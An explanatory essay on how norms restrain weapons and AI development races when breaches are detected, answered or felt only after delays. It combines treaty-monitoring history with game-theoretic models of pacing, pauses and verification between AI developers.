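# How long-term norms restrain destructive technology races when feedback is slow

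## What a norm against a technology race is, and what slow feedback means

A norm against a technology race is a shared understanding that rivals should hold back from some dangerous weapon or technology, even though each might gain by going ahead alone. How well the norm holds depends a good deal on how long it takes anyone to learn of a breach, and that delay varies enormously from weapon to weapon.

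On 3 September 2017 North Korea exploded a nuclear device under a mountain. The shock waves took about 11 minutes to reach a seismic station in Norway, 7,360 kilometres away, according to the Norwegian report *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017). The CTBTO, which monitors for breaches of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, published a location for the explosion the same day and prepared to brief its member states (CTBTO, 2017). More than 100 of its stations contributed to the analysis, according to its *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test*.

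A germ-weapons laboratory produces no shock wave to reveal it to outsiders. The Soviet Union secretly ran a large germ-weapons programme for years in breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The convention has no monitoring system that might have detected the programme. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, attributes the lack of monitoring to a belief that biological weapons were less effective on the battlefield than chemical weapons, whose treaty does have monitoring.

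### Norms, races and what a norm can forbid

Political scientists mostly agree that a norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor, whether or not it is written into law. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, add that a norm carries a sense of "ought", which sets it apart from other rules. They borrow a formula from the political scientist James Fearon: "good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B and C". For example, "responsible states do not test nuclear weapons" is a norm against one step in a nuclear race.

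A norm's "ought" can start out as practical rather than moral. Romaniuk and Grice (2018), in *Norm Evolution Theory and World Politics*, cite Audie Klotz's point that some standards have purely functional origins. For example, a ban might begin as a convenient bargain between general staffs, and officers might only later become ashamed to break it.

Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in the justifications given for behaviour. When the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised the emerging norm against them, since without the norm it would have had nothing to explain. But it still used the mines, so they treat the existence of a norm and its effect on behaviour as separate questions. They are right to, because a researcher who infers a norm from restraint cannot then use the norm to explain that restraint.

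Internalisation is the process by which an actor comes to obey a norm without expecting reward or punishment from others. Finnemore and Sikkink describe its final stage as one in which nobody discusses whether to comply, so discussion is a good sign of a young norm but a poor sign of an old one. It is therefore hard to tell a government that would never consider building a weapon from one that thinks the weapon useless, because both leave hardly any written evidence.

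A technology race is a contest that harms or endangers both sides, in which each advances a capability because it fears the other will. Two states that want a weapon for its own sake are not in a race, because neither would stop if the other did. Trager sees a possible race in lethal autonomous weapons, which need no human operator, because without regulation, states trying to keep up with adversaries may deploy them before adequate safety testing.

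A norm can forbid the use of a weapon, its testing, its possession or its development. Norms against use are by far the oldest. Trager traces them back to the twelfth century, when the Catholic Church tried to ban projectile weapons in wars between Christians. In the Hague Declaration of 1899, 32 states, by Romaniuk and Grice's count, agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 reinforced the ban. Attempts to control weapons in peacetime were rare before 1945, though the Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships. Since then, governments have agreed to ban nuclear tests, to limit possession of nuclear weapons to a few states, and not to develop biological weapons.

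These acts differ in how easily outsiders can see them. The victims of a gas attack know it has happened. A stockpile can sit in a bunker, and early development may look like ordinary research, so a norm on development is most exposed to slow feedback. This ordering is rough, since Trager points out that autonomous weapons could allow visible attacks that nobody can attribute.

A norm does not require a treaty in force. After North Korea's test of May 2009, the head of the monitoring organisation called it "a serious violation of the norm established by" the test-ban treaty, according to CTBTO's *Initial Findings On The DPRK's Announced Test* (2009). The treaty was not in force then, nor was it in 2017, when WFDD's *Here's How Big North Korea's Latest Nuclear Test Actually Was* noted that the United States and other countries were paying for its sensors anyway. On Finnemore and Sikkink's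 account, a treaty adds a clearer idea of what counts as a violation and a procedure for coordinating disapproval and sanctions. It does not guarantee compliance, as the Soviet biological programme shows.

### Three lags and a missing comparison

"Slow feedback" lumps together several delays that have different causes.

The **detection lag** is the time between a breach and its discovery by others. For the Soviet programme it ran to years. For a nuclear test it is minutes or hours, with a complication: seismometers register an explosion, but only airborne radioactivity can prove that it was nuclear. After North Korea's test of 12 February 2013, CTBTO reported matching radioactivity on 23 April, ten weeks later. Sometimes the proof never comes, because much depends on whether the underground cavity leaks, as The Conversation's *North Korea tests not just a bomb but the global nuclear monitoring*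 explains. (North Korea had announced the 2013 test the same morning, so little hung on the wait.)

The **response lag** is the time between the discovery of a breach and a response that penalizes the violator. Iraq used poison gas against Iran in the 1980s, and United Nations investigators documented it during the war. Finnemore and Sikkink cite near-universal sanctions and invasive inspections as enforcement of the norms on chemical and biological weapons, but these came only after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had led to the Gulf War of 1991.

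The **consequence lag** is the time between an act and the harm that the norm exists to prevent. Trager's civilian example of cutting corners is the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, whose designers seem to have put efficiency ahead of safety. The design dates from the 1960s, and until the explosion in 1986, people could easily see the savings but not most of the danger.

Verification, meaning the inspections, sensors and data exchange that parties use to check on each other, shortens only the delay in detecting a breach. It doesn't help governments agree on a response to a breach they already know about, and it doesn't make the eventual harm visible any sooner.

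The fourth difficulty is that when nothing bad happens, nobody can tell whether the norm prevented it. This would remain true even if every breach came to light at once. Trager concedes that nobody can be very certain which biological weapons governments would have developed, stockpiled and used without the convention. He suspects that they would have used more of them, given how willing some leaders have been to shock and intimidate. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on a judgement about leaders, since there is no world without the convention to compare against. He also observes that only one state, Syria, has recently claimed to possess such weapons. This could mean that the convention works, that few governments want the weapons, or that those that have them keep quiet, as the Soviet Union did.

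### Two games

Game theory offers a simple model of why restraint is hard and how delay affects it. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) describes the prisoner's dilemma, in which the authorities hold two suspects and can convict them only on a minor charge unless at least one talks. If only one talks, that suspect goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both get moderate sentences, and if neither talks, both get light ones. Each suspect does better by talking, whatever the other does, so both talk and end up worse off than if they had both kept quiet.

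The stag hunt is a different kind of game. A group of hunters surrounds a stag, and all will eat well if everyone stays in place. If one hunter runs after a passing rabbit, he eats a little, but the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Nobody prefers the rabbit to the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to run does better by running too.

Two states can take the place of the suspects and the hunters, each choosing whether to hold back from a technology or race for it. The numbers below are illustrative, and each state prefers a higher number for itself.

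| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races while the rival holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Swapping only the 5 and the 3 changes the problem. In the stag hunt, each state prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, so the obstacle is mistrust. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice as long as the rival is more than one-third likely to hold back too. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, trust is not enough, because a state has the most to gain from racing when it is sure its rival will hold back. Secrecy therefore does harm in both games, but for different reasons. In the prisoner's dilemma it helps a state hide its cheating, while in the stag hunt it makes a state that would prefer mutual restraint fear that its rival is racing.

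A norm can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Oye notes that states may internalise norms and so change their own payoffs. Suppose an actor that has internalised the norm loses 3 points by racing against a rival who holds back, even if nobody else finds out. The payoff for racing against such a rival then falls from 5 to 2, below the 3 for mutual restraint, so the actor does better by holding back if its rival does too.

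Not every case of restraint is a solution to one of these games, though. Oye passes on a warning from Harrison Wagner, another international relations scholar, that anyone explaining a conflict should first check whether the parties had a common interest to realise, and anyone explaining cooperation should first check whether any party stood to gain by cheating. The second check gives sceptics their best argument against claims for norms, because a state needs no norm to make it give up something it does not want. Trager himself says that the chemical and biological conventions were easier to reach because some powerful countries thought other weapons in their arsenals were more effective.

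### Why repetition helps, and what it needs

Rivals usually face each other again, and this changes their incentives in the prisoner's dilemma. How much depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period ahead is worth today. With a discount factor of 0.9, 3 points next year are worth 2.7 now. The factor is low when a government is impatient (Oye mentions leaders in their final term) or when it doubts that the relationship will last.

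Suppose that under the norm, each state holds back until the other one races, and then races in every later period. A state that breaks the norm gets 5 instead of 3, an immediate gain of 2 points. In every later period it gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. With discount factor $\delta$, those later losses are worth $2\delta/(1-\delta)$ today, which equals 2 when $\delta$ is one half. Restraint therefore gives the higher total payoff when $\delta$ is above one half. States follow the norm because breaking it would end future cooperation, even though no court or world government enforces it. Milder strategies such as Tit-for-Tat, which copies the rival's last move, also depend on present conduct affecting future benefits.

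The link depends on conditions, set out by Oye, that technology races make harder to meet. Each side must be able to tell cooperation from defection, which is hard when the parties disagree about what counts as a breach or when governments cannot see one another's violations. Each must also be able to respond in kind, but domestic arms suppliers and defence planners resist having their programmes switched on and off. While a breach stays hidden, the violator keeps gaining 5 points a period, and the punishment counts for less the longer it is delayed.

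The payoffs must also stay roughly the same from round to round. Oye says military budgets fit this condition fairly well, but a surprise attack that favours the attacker does not, because it alters every later round. A technical breakthrough that settled the contest would have the same effect, so the promise of future cooperation would be worth little compared with achieving it.

### Consequences or propriety

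This assumes that governments calculate. March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, call this the logic of consequences, in which actors compare alternatives by their likely results for their own aims, knowing that others do the same. They also describe a logic of appropriateness, in which actors work out what sort of situation they are in and what an actor of their kind properly does in it. A defence ministry might decline to develop nerve gas because the likely reprisals outweigh the gain, or because it regards nerve gas as something a decent army does not make.

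The two accounts lead to different predictions when feedback is slow. If governments weigh consequences, compliance should fall as detection and response take longer. It should be weakest for hidden development, stronger for tests and open use, and recover when inspectors arrive. If governments do what they think proper, these delays should matter much less, and compliance should depend on how clearly the rule covers the case and how firmly the government identifies with it.

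March and Olsen suggest several ways in which the logics of consequences and appropriateness might fit together. In one, the clearer logic tends to dominate, so appropriateness counts for more when identities and their rules are clear but consequences are not. Slow feedback makes consequences unclear, so norms might matter most where enforcement is worst.

This argument has limits. The rule has to be clear, and for a new technology it often is not. It is hard to say, for example, when defensive research on a pathogen becomes work on a weapon. March and Olsen also suggest that actors rely more on rules as they gain experience of a situation, and they have had little time to gain experience with a new technology. Some of the motives that Finnemore and Sikkink list also depend on an audience. They write that leaders want to think well of themselves and want others to think well of them, but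 only the first motive still applies when nobody is watching.

Behavior alone will seldom show which account is right, because each side can reinterpret the other's evidence. Those who explain behavior by calculation can say that actors follow rules to save effort, while those who explain it by rules can say that calculating is itself a rule some actors follow. The best evidence is what actors do when they expect no one to see, and the reasons they give in private.

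Different kinds of evidence address these to different degrees. Formal models can show whether restraint is possible at a given delay for actors with given aims, but not whether real governments have those aims. Laboratory experiments can lengthen the delay and hold everything else fixed, but the stakes are small. Survey experiments and wargames ask about the actual weapons, but participants don't have to live with their choices. Case histories use minutes and archives to get closest to motive, but they cover only a few events that nobody can rerun. Treaty records covering many states reveal broad patterns, but states choose which treaties to join, so those that comply may be the ones that never wanted the weapon. The recent conduct of armed forces and AI developers can show whether restraint holds during competition, even where the harm it is meant to prevent has not yet happened.

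## Models of cooperation when cheating is seen late

The longer a breach stays hidden, the less the threat of lost cooperation deters it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, simple algebra gives the longest detection delay at which restraint can still be sustained.

Suppose a state that breaks the norm earns $T$ points a year for $L$ years, until its rival discovers the breach and responds. After that both sides race, and the violator earns $P$ a year for ever. A state that keeps the norm earns $R$ a year for ever. With a discount factor of $\delta$, restraint is worth $R/(1-\delta)$ and cheating is worth

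$$\frac{T(1-\delta^L)+P\delta^L}{1-\delta}$$

so restraint pays at least as well when

$$\delta^L \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

The left side is today's value of a point due in $L$ years. The right side is the yearly gain from cheating divided by the violator's yearly loss once its rival responds. With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs ($T=5$, $R=3$ and $P=1$), the right side is one half. If $\delta$ is 0.9 a year, a future point loses half its value in about 6.6 years, so that is the longest lag at which cooperation can hold. If $\delta$ is 0.95, the longest lag is about 13.5 years.

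$L$ is the time from the breach to the response, or the detection lag plus the response lag. At a discount factor of 0.9, five years of secrecy followed by two years of diplomatic argument would exceed the tolerable lag of 6.6 years. Making cheating less profitable extends the tolerable lag more than making punishment harsher does. Lowering $T$ by one point raises it to 10.4 years, while lowering $P$ by one point raises it to only 8.7.

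The lag $L$ is usually uncertain, so the average value of $\delta^L$ has to reach one half. Early discoveries raise that average more than late ones lower it, so an unpredictable lag deters better than a fixed lag of the same average length. If discovery is equally likely at every moment, a state with a discount factor of 0.9 will hold back even when the average lag is 9.5 years. Breaches that are never discovered are a much worse problem. If more than half of them stay hidden for good, no discount factor is high enough, because even a perfectly patient state does better on average by cheating.

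### When delay need not destroy cooperation

The folk theorems of game theory show, roughly, that if players care enough about the future, repeated play can support nearly any outcome that gives each player more than the worst the others can force on them. Most early proofs assumed that players immediately see each other's moves, or some sign of them. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends the result to fixed delays that differ between pairs of players.

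*Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2014) models random delays, where no player knows when the others have received their news. In the simplest case, the delay has an upper limit, say three years. The players can then divide the game into four "threads", the first made up of years 1, 5, 9 and so on, the second of years 2, 6, 10 and so on. In year 5 they respond only to what happened in year 1, which everyone has seen by then. Each thread is the original game without delay, except that its rounds are four years apart, so the discount factor is $\delta^4$ instead of $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.9, $\delta^4$ is about 0.66, still above the one half that restraint requires.

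Delay of this kind has the same effect as impatience, and enough patience makes up for it. When the delay has no upper limit, Fudenberg and colleagues need more assumptions. With two players, signals must almost always arrive and must be nearly accurate when they do. With larger groups and noisier signals, players must also be able to message each other quickly, and when one player misses a signal, another must be likely to have seen it. That last condition favours several independent monitors over one shared source, whose failure would leave every player without a signal. Players must also know which period each signal refers to, so an intelligence report that a rival broke the rules at some point in the past would not be enough.

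Slow reporting can even make cooperation easier. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991), Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce compared the effects of a lower interest rate, a shorter period for which players are stuck with their actions, and a shorter lag before they receive accumulated information. The three changes are equivalent if monitoring is perfect. When monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes make it harder if the interest rate is already low.

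Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a sensor raises an alarm in 10 per cent of years when a rival is complying and in 50 per cent of years when it is cheating. A government that retaliates at every alarm has a 65 per cent chance of punishing a compliant rival at least once in ten years. If the government instead collects ten yearly readings and retaliates only when four or more are alarms, the chance of wrongful punishment falls to about 1 per cent, and the government still catches a persistent cheat 83 per cent of the time. Pooling doubtful evidence before acting therefore improves judgement, and patient players lose little by waiting. It doesn't help if the evidence never arrives, or if the violator can do something irreversible in the meantime.

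### Why a race is harsher than a repeated game

The folk theorems assume the same game in every round, so the violator is back on equal terms with its rival once the rival responds. But in a technology race, the violator keeps what it built during the lag.

Suppose each year of undetected racing gives the violator a permanent lead worth 0.2 points a year. After $L$ undetected years, it then earns $1+0.2L$ points a year instead of 1. With the other payoffs as before and a discount factor of 0.9, the longest tolerable lag falls from 6.6 years to about 4.3.

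The lead also limits what patience can do. In the ordinary repeated game, a state will hold back at any fixed lag if its discount factor is close enough to 1. Here, after ten years of secret racing, the violator's lead is worth 2 points a year, so even after discovery it earns the 3 points that restraint would have given it. The response leaves it no worse off than if it had kept the norm, so being patient gives it no more reason to fear the response. The theorems on observation lags therefore give less reason to expect restraint with weapons and AI than with, say, price-fixing.

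### Pacing when progress stays hidden

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh build the enduring lead into a full model. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow the development of a technology, without government intervention, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for such a slowdown shortly before, under the name "pacing the frontier".

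Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of institutions, advances at a fixed speed $g < 1$. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard $\lambda$ is the rate of disaster, roughly the chance per unit of time. It can rise with distance above the threshold, but a constant hazard is simpler to explain.

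A firm with capability $A$ facing a rival with capability $B$ earns profit at the rate $e^{\alpha A-\beta B}$, where $\alpha$ measures how much the firm gains from its own progress, $\beta$ measures how much it loses from its rival's, and $\alpha > \beta$. Both firms discount the future at rate $r$. If they pace, they move together along the safety threshold at speed $g$.

With no lag, the outcome depends on where the hazard falls relative to two thresholds. The lower one is $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the extra growth in profit that both firms get by racing side by side instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so trust or inspection would not make them pace. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, so other people might still strongly prefer pacing. They note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took some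 of society's losses into account.

The upper level is $(1-g)\alpha$. Between the two levels, both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but neither can bring it about alone. Joint pacing and joint racing can each be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy while the other keeps to its own. This is close to the stag hunt. In one example, a firm slightly ahead considers slowing down against a rival that will race regardless. Slowing gives it 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit and racing immediately gives it 0.3448, so slowing alone is irrational, though the difference is small.

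The lag comes in when a firm keeps a new model internal for a time $L$ before deploying it. The rival cannot see the model until then, and the model produces neither profit nor danger until then. A firm can therefore race for $L$ units of time before its rival reacts, by which point it is ahead by $L(1-g)$. The rival then races too but never catches up, since nobody can go faster than speed 1. Relative to current profit, and with a constant hazard, this deviation is worth

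$$B(L)=\int_0^L e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda)s}\,ds \;+\; e^{\beta(1-g)L}\int_L^\infty e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda)s}\,ds.$$

The first integral covers the period when the rival is still pacing. The second covers the race that follows, and the factor in front of it is the lasting reward for the lead. Continued pacing is worth $1/[r-g(\alpha-\beta)]$. Since $B(L)$ grows with $L$, pacing is worth at least as much as cheating only up to a lag $L^*$, where the two are equal.

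Fudenberg and Koh prove (Proposition 4) that pacing is impossible at any lag if the hazard is below the lower level, possible only if the lag is no longer than $L^*$ when the hazard is between the two levels, and possible at any lag if the hazard is at or above the upper level.

A worked case gives some idea of the sizes. Take $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $r=3$ and $g=0.5$, values that Fudenberg and Koh use in one of their own examples. The two hazard levels are then 0.5 and 1.0, pacing is worth 0.4, and setting $B(L)$ equal to 0.4 gives

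$$L^*=\frac{-\ln\left[0.8(2+\lambda)(1-\lambda)\right]}{1.5+\lambda}$$

for hazards between the two levels. The arithmetic here, including the table, is ours and not Fudenberg and Koh's.

| Hazard per unit of time | Longest lag at which pacing is possible |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None, since pacing fails even without a lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

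These time units don't correspond to a fixed number of years. If one unit were 30 years, the firms would discount at 10 per cent a year, and a hazard of 2 per cent a year would allow a lag of about 2.6 years, while 3 per cent would allow about 18. But a racing firm's profit would then grow by only about 7 per cent a year while its rival stood still, which is slow for a technology race. The proportions are more informative than the years. Raising the hazard by half, from 0.6 to 0.9 per unit, makes the tolerable lag about seven times longer.

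Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety work also favours pacing, because a firm that paces gives up less growth when the threshold moves quickly. In the worked case, if $g$ rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the upper level would fall to 0.6, and a hazard of 0.6 would then allow pacing at any lag instead of only at lags of up to 0.09 units. Quicker detection may therefore not be the most powerful way to make restraint possible.

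In this model, the threat to race that sustains pacing at intermediate hazards is also credible. A firm that discovers its rival has cheated gains more by racing than it loses through the added danger, whatever it believes its rival is still hiding. At high hazards the threat may not be credible, but pacing doesn't depend on it, because a firm does best by keeping to the safety threshold even against a rival that would never retaliate. Restraint between two firms at high hazards should therefore not be credited to a norm, since the danger alone is enough to explain it.

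These results show what is possible, but Fudenberg and Koh also show that with any lag, joint racing remains an equilibrium, even when the hazard is high. A firm that expects its rival to race gains nothing by slowing down, because the rival's technology will create the danger anyway. Each firm therefore needs a reason to expect pacing from the other, and a norm could provide one even if neither firm feels obliged to obey it. The model does not explain how such expectations form.

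Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

### Waiting for proof that a rival has stopped

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the opposite case, in which a firm that stops cannot immediately show its rival that it has. The two firms in the model both advance at full speed until they stop for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it disappears once both have stopped.

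Beyond some point in the race, the danger outweighs what a firm would gain by advancing further against a rival that has stopped. If firms observe each other instantly, a firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so in every equilibrium the race ends there or earlier.

Now suppose each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The firm that stops first loses profits as its rival advances, and it is still exposed to disaster until the rival notices. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although equilibria in which they do stop also exist. If the news travels fast enough, every equilibrium ends the race in finite time. Each firm would still rather stop second, but it benefits from holding out only until the news arrives, so the expected overshoot past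 the ceiling shrinks towards zero as the delay does.

The numerical example uses a discount rate of 0.1, a hazard of 1, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$. As multiples of current profit, racing for ever is worth about 1.2, stopping while the rival never notices is worth 0.7, and a joint stop is worth 10. The equilibrium with endless racing disappears once the average delay is below 15 units of time, although a race lasts only one unit on average before disaster strikes. A firm would therefore stop first even if it expected the news to take more than ten times as long as the disaster, because a joint stop is worth so much that even a small chance of being noticed in time is enough.

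Distrust affects the outcome more than delay does. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever it learns. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the odds that the rival is rational, and find that at low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At medium trust, two rational firms may both stop at once or both race forever. At high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit, and quadrupling the odds cuts that limit to one sixteenth of its previous value.

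Faster news moves the boundaries of these zones in opposite directions, because there are two ways to end the race. One firm can stop first and hope that the other follows, which faster news makes safer. Alternatively, both can stop at an agreed moment, each without proof that the other has done so. Faster news undermines this arrangement, because a firm loses little by waiting for proof. It has little reason to stop on trust at noon if confirmation of the rival's stop will arrive by one o'clock, and if both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops.

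In the same example, odds of 0.09 correspond to a belief that the rival has about an 8 per cent chance of being rational.

| Average delay before news arrives | What can happen between two rational firms |
|---|---|
| Longer than about 2.3 units | Both stop at once, or both race for ever |
| Between about 2.3 and 0.56 units | Both race for ever in every equilibrium |
| Shorter than about 0.56 units | The chance of an endless race has an upper limit, which falls as news speeds up |

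A verification system that cut the delay from 3 units to 1 would remove the only chance of stopping the race, while one that cut it to a quarter of a unit would restore some chance. Under the formula, the probability that two rational firms race forever can still be as high as 30 per cent at these odds, even when news is almost instant.

In the example, faster detection does harm only when each firm puts the chance of a rational rival between 7 and 12 per cent. Below about 5 per cent, no speed of detection guarantees anything. Above 12 per cent, faster detection moves the firms from the medium zone to the high one without disaster in between. These thresholds are low because a joint stop is worth so much more than a race, and they would be higher if the two payoffs were closer. The mechanism is still believable, and it applies to agreements that depend on both sides acting together before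 either has proof. For an existing norm that a hidden breach might break, the first of Fudenberg and Koh's two models fits better, and in that model faster detection never does harm.

### How far the assumptions can stretch

Both race models have two players. Fudenberg and Koh note that when firms observe each other instantly, the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for larger groups, since each firm that stops knows the remaining ones will see it. The results are harder to extend to larger groups when observation is delayed or firms doubt that their rivals are rational. If a firm thinks each of its five rivals is 90 per cent likely to be rational, and their types are independent, it should put the chance that all five are rational at only 59 per cent. In both models the most advanced developer determines the danger, so one that refuses to stop can expose everyone else to it.

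Both models also assume that the firms know the hazard and agree about it, which may be the least realistic assumption for a technology whose harm nobody has yet seen. In the worked case for pacing, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.9 would accept a lag of 0.61 units, while a firm that puts it at 0.4 would rather have both race. Inspecting laboratories would not settle that dispute, because they disagree about the technology, not about each other's conduct. With a long consequence lag, experience won't settle it soon either.

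The effect of a higher hazard depends on whether stopping removes the danger. In *Racing to Ruin* it does, so a higher hazard shortens the race. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if the danger persists after everyone has stopped, a uniformly higher hazard prolongs the race, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less to protect. They also expect different results if firms can stop and later resume. The threat to resume could support a stop earlier than their ceiling or sustain the race beyond it. This is a serious gap because most real moratoria are reversible, and Fudenberg and Koh say they are working on it.

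The assumption that the two firms are identical is easier to relax, at least without a lag. For a limited range of hazards, Fudenberg and Koh let the firms have different profit functions and find that permanent pacing is possible only if each firm, at every stage, prefers it to mutual racing. Unequal starting points create another problem, because the leader must give up its lead for safety. In the pacing strategy Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader slows down or pauses while the other firm races to catch up. If the leader is already too far above the threshold, it keeps racing instead.

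Finally, these models assume that a firm faces no internal penalty for breaking its word. In the simple inequality, a penalty of one point a year while the firm cheats has the same effect as a smaller gain, and raises the tolerable lag from 6.6 years to 10.4. At two points a year, cheating is not worthwhile at any lag. In the pacing model with a hazard of 0.6, a penalty worth 16 per cent of the cheat's subsequent profits, perhaps because staff resigned in protest, would be enough to remove the limit on the lag. A fairly small internal penalty could therefore replace a great deal of monitoring, if it lasts. The models also hold the lag and the gains from cheating fixed, although cheaper computing power could change both during a long race.

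## Models of how the cost of breaking a norm changes over time

A norm strong enough to restrain a state today may be too weak in ten years, because the gain from cheating, the chance of getting caught and the state's own reluctance to cheat can all change. A simple inequality keeps track of them. A state complies as long as

$$p\,\delta^L S + m \ge G.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that others discover a breach and $S$ is what the violator loses from their sanction. As before, $\delta$ is the discount factor and $L$ is the number of years before the sanction takes effect. The internal cost $m$ is what the violator loses even if nobody else finds out, and $G$ is the gain from the breach.

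Suppose $p=0.5$, $S=40$, $\delta=0.9$ and $G=10$. A sanction that takes effect after two years has a present value of 16.2, which exceeds $G$, so it is enough on its own to make the state comply. With a ten-year delay, the present value is only 7.0, and the state complies only if its internal cost is at least 3.0.

As a technology matures, the gain from cheating, $G$, usually rises. If $G$ grows by 5 per cent a year, it reaches 16.3 after ten years, and with the ten-year delay the internal cost must then be 9.3. The internal cost has to triple even though the gain has risen by less than two-thirds, because the sanction has not grown. By then, even with a two-year delay, the sanction is slightly too small to offset the gain on its own.

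**The chance of detection.** Better monitoring raises $p$. With a ten-year delay and the original gain, if $p$ rose from 0.5 to 0.72, the sanction would be enough without the internal cost. Once the gain has grown to 16.3, even certain detection is not enough, because the sanction is worth only 13.9. Also cutting the delay to eight years would raise the sanction's value to 17.2, which exceeds the gain.

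Habit may raise the internal cost of breaking the norm, $m$, if March and Olsen are right that actors rely more on rules as they gain experience. In this example, $m$ would have to rise by about 12 per cent a year for ten years to keep up with the growing gain.

**A rival's breach** can lower $S$ and $m$ together. Part of the sanction is the loss of the rival's restraint, and a rival that is already racing has no restraint to withdraw. The breach also gives officials who want to race an excuse. For a state with a ten-year delay that was just willing to comply, halving both terms would cut their total from 10 (7.0 plus 3.0) to 5.0, against a gain of 10. Gradual changes may therefore weaken a norm for years without visible effect until a single breach ends it.

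### Growing computing power during a pause

The terms sometimes change together. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), studies a pause in AI development during which computing power keeps growing. This growth makes cheating faster, so the same monitoring is less likely to catch it in time.

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research. If the follower cheats, it advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader already knows, which closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month. As the gap narrows, there is less to pick up and the follower has to rely mostly on its own research, so it needs 12 months, not six, to catch up with a leader that has stopped advancing.

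In the model, computing power doubles every six months whether or not there is a pause. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only every year. A secret programme that starts two years into the pause therefore has four times the research capacity of one that starts on the first day, and it catches up in less than half the time. The gap between the countries' AI systems does not change over those two years, so someone who watched only the gap would miss the growing danger.

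The leader's time to respond is the follower's catch-up time minus any delay in restarting the leader's programme. Gan asks how much monitoring that response time requires. In the example, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race. If cheating is discovered in time, the result is an open race. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 per cent, since $0.32\times1.0+0.68\times3.2$ is about 2.5.

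Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 points it gains from cooperating. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 points buys enough monitoring to uncover a continuing breach after 18 months on average. At that rate, the chance of discovery reaches 32 per cent after 6.89 months, which is the critical window. If the follower can catch up faster than that, any monitoring good enough to deter it costs more than cooperation is worth.

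| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The two countries can sustain cooperation until month 18.9, when the catch-up time reaches 6.89 months. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation can last only until month 10.9. If the countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation can last until month 25.5, because this makes the pause safer and therefore worth more. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until at least month 31.8, after which the game no longer applies because too little of the 36-month pause remains for a country that cheats to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is impossible from the start.

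Gan's calibration is a scenario that takes several inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan says no evidence guides the values that the countries place on survival and control. The dates are also sensitive to how similar the rivals are. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

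A more basic problem is that cheating is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it for coercion. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first.

Gan's game leaves out internal cost, but adding it has a large effect. If a government lost 0.2 points by cheating, whether or not anyone found out, the required chance of discovery would fall from 32 to 23 per cent and the critical window would shrink to about 4.6 months. The follower's catch-up time would not fall that far until shortly before month 30. If the loss were 0.7 points, a government would never gain by cheating and the agreement would need no monitoring.

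### How near the prize is

Gan holds the reward for cheating fixed, but it may depend on how soon the race will end. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines this with a model in which AI developers copy whichever strategy has the highest payoff.

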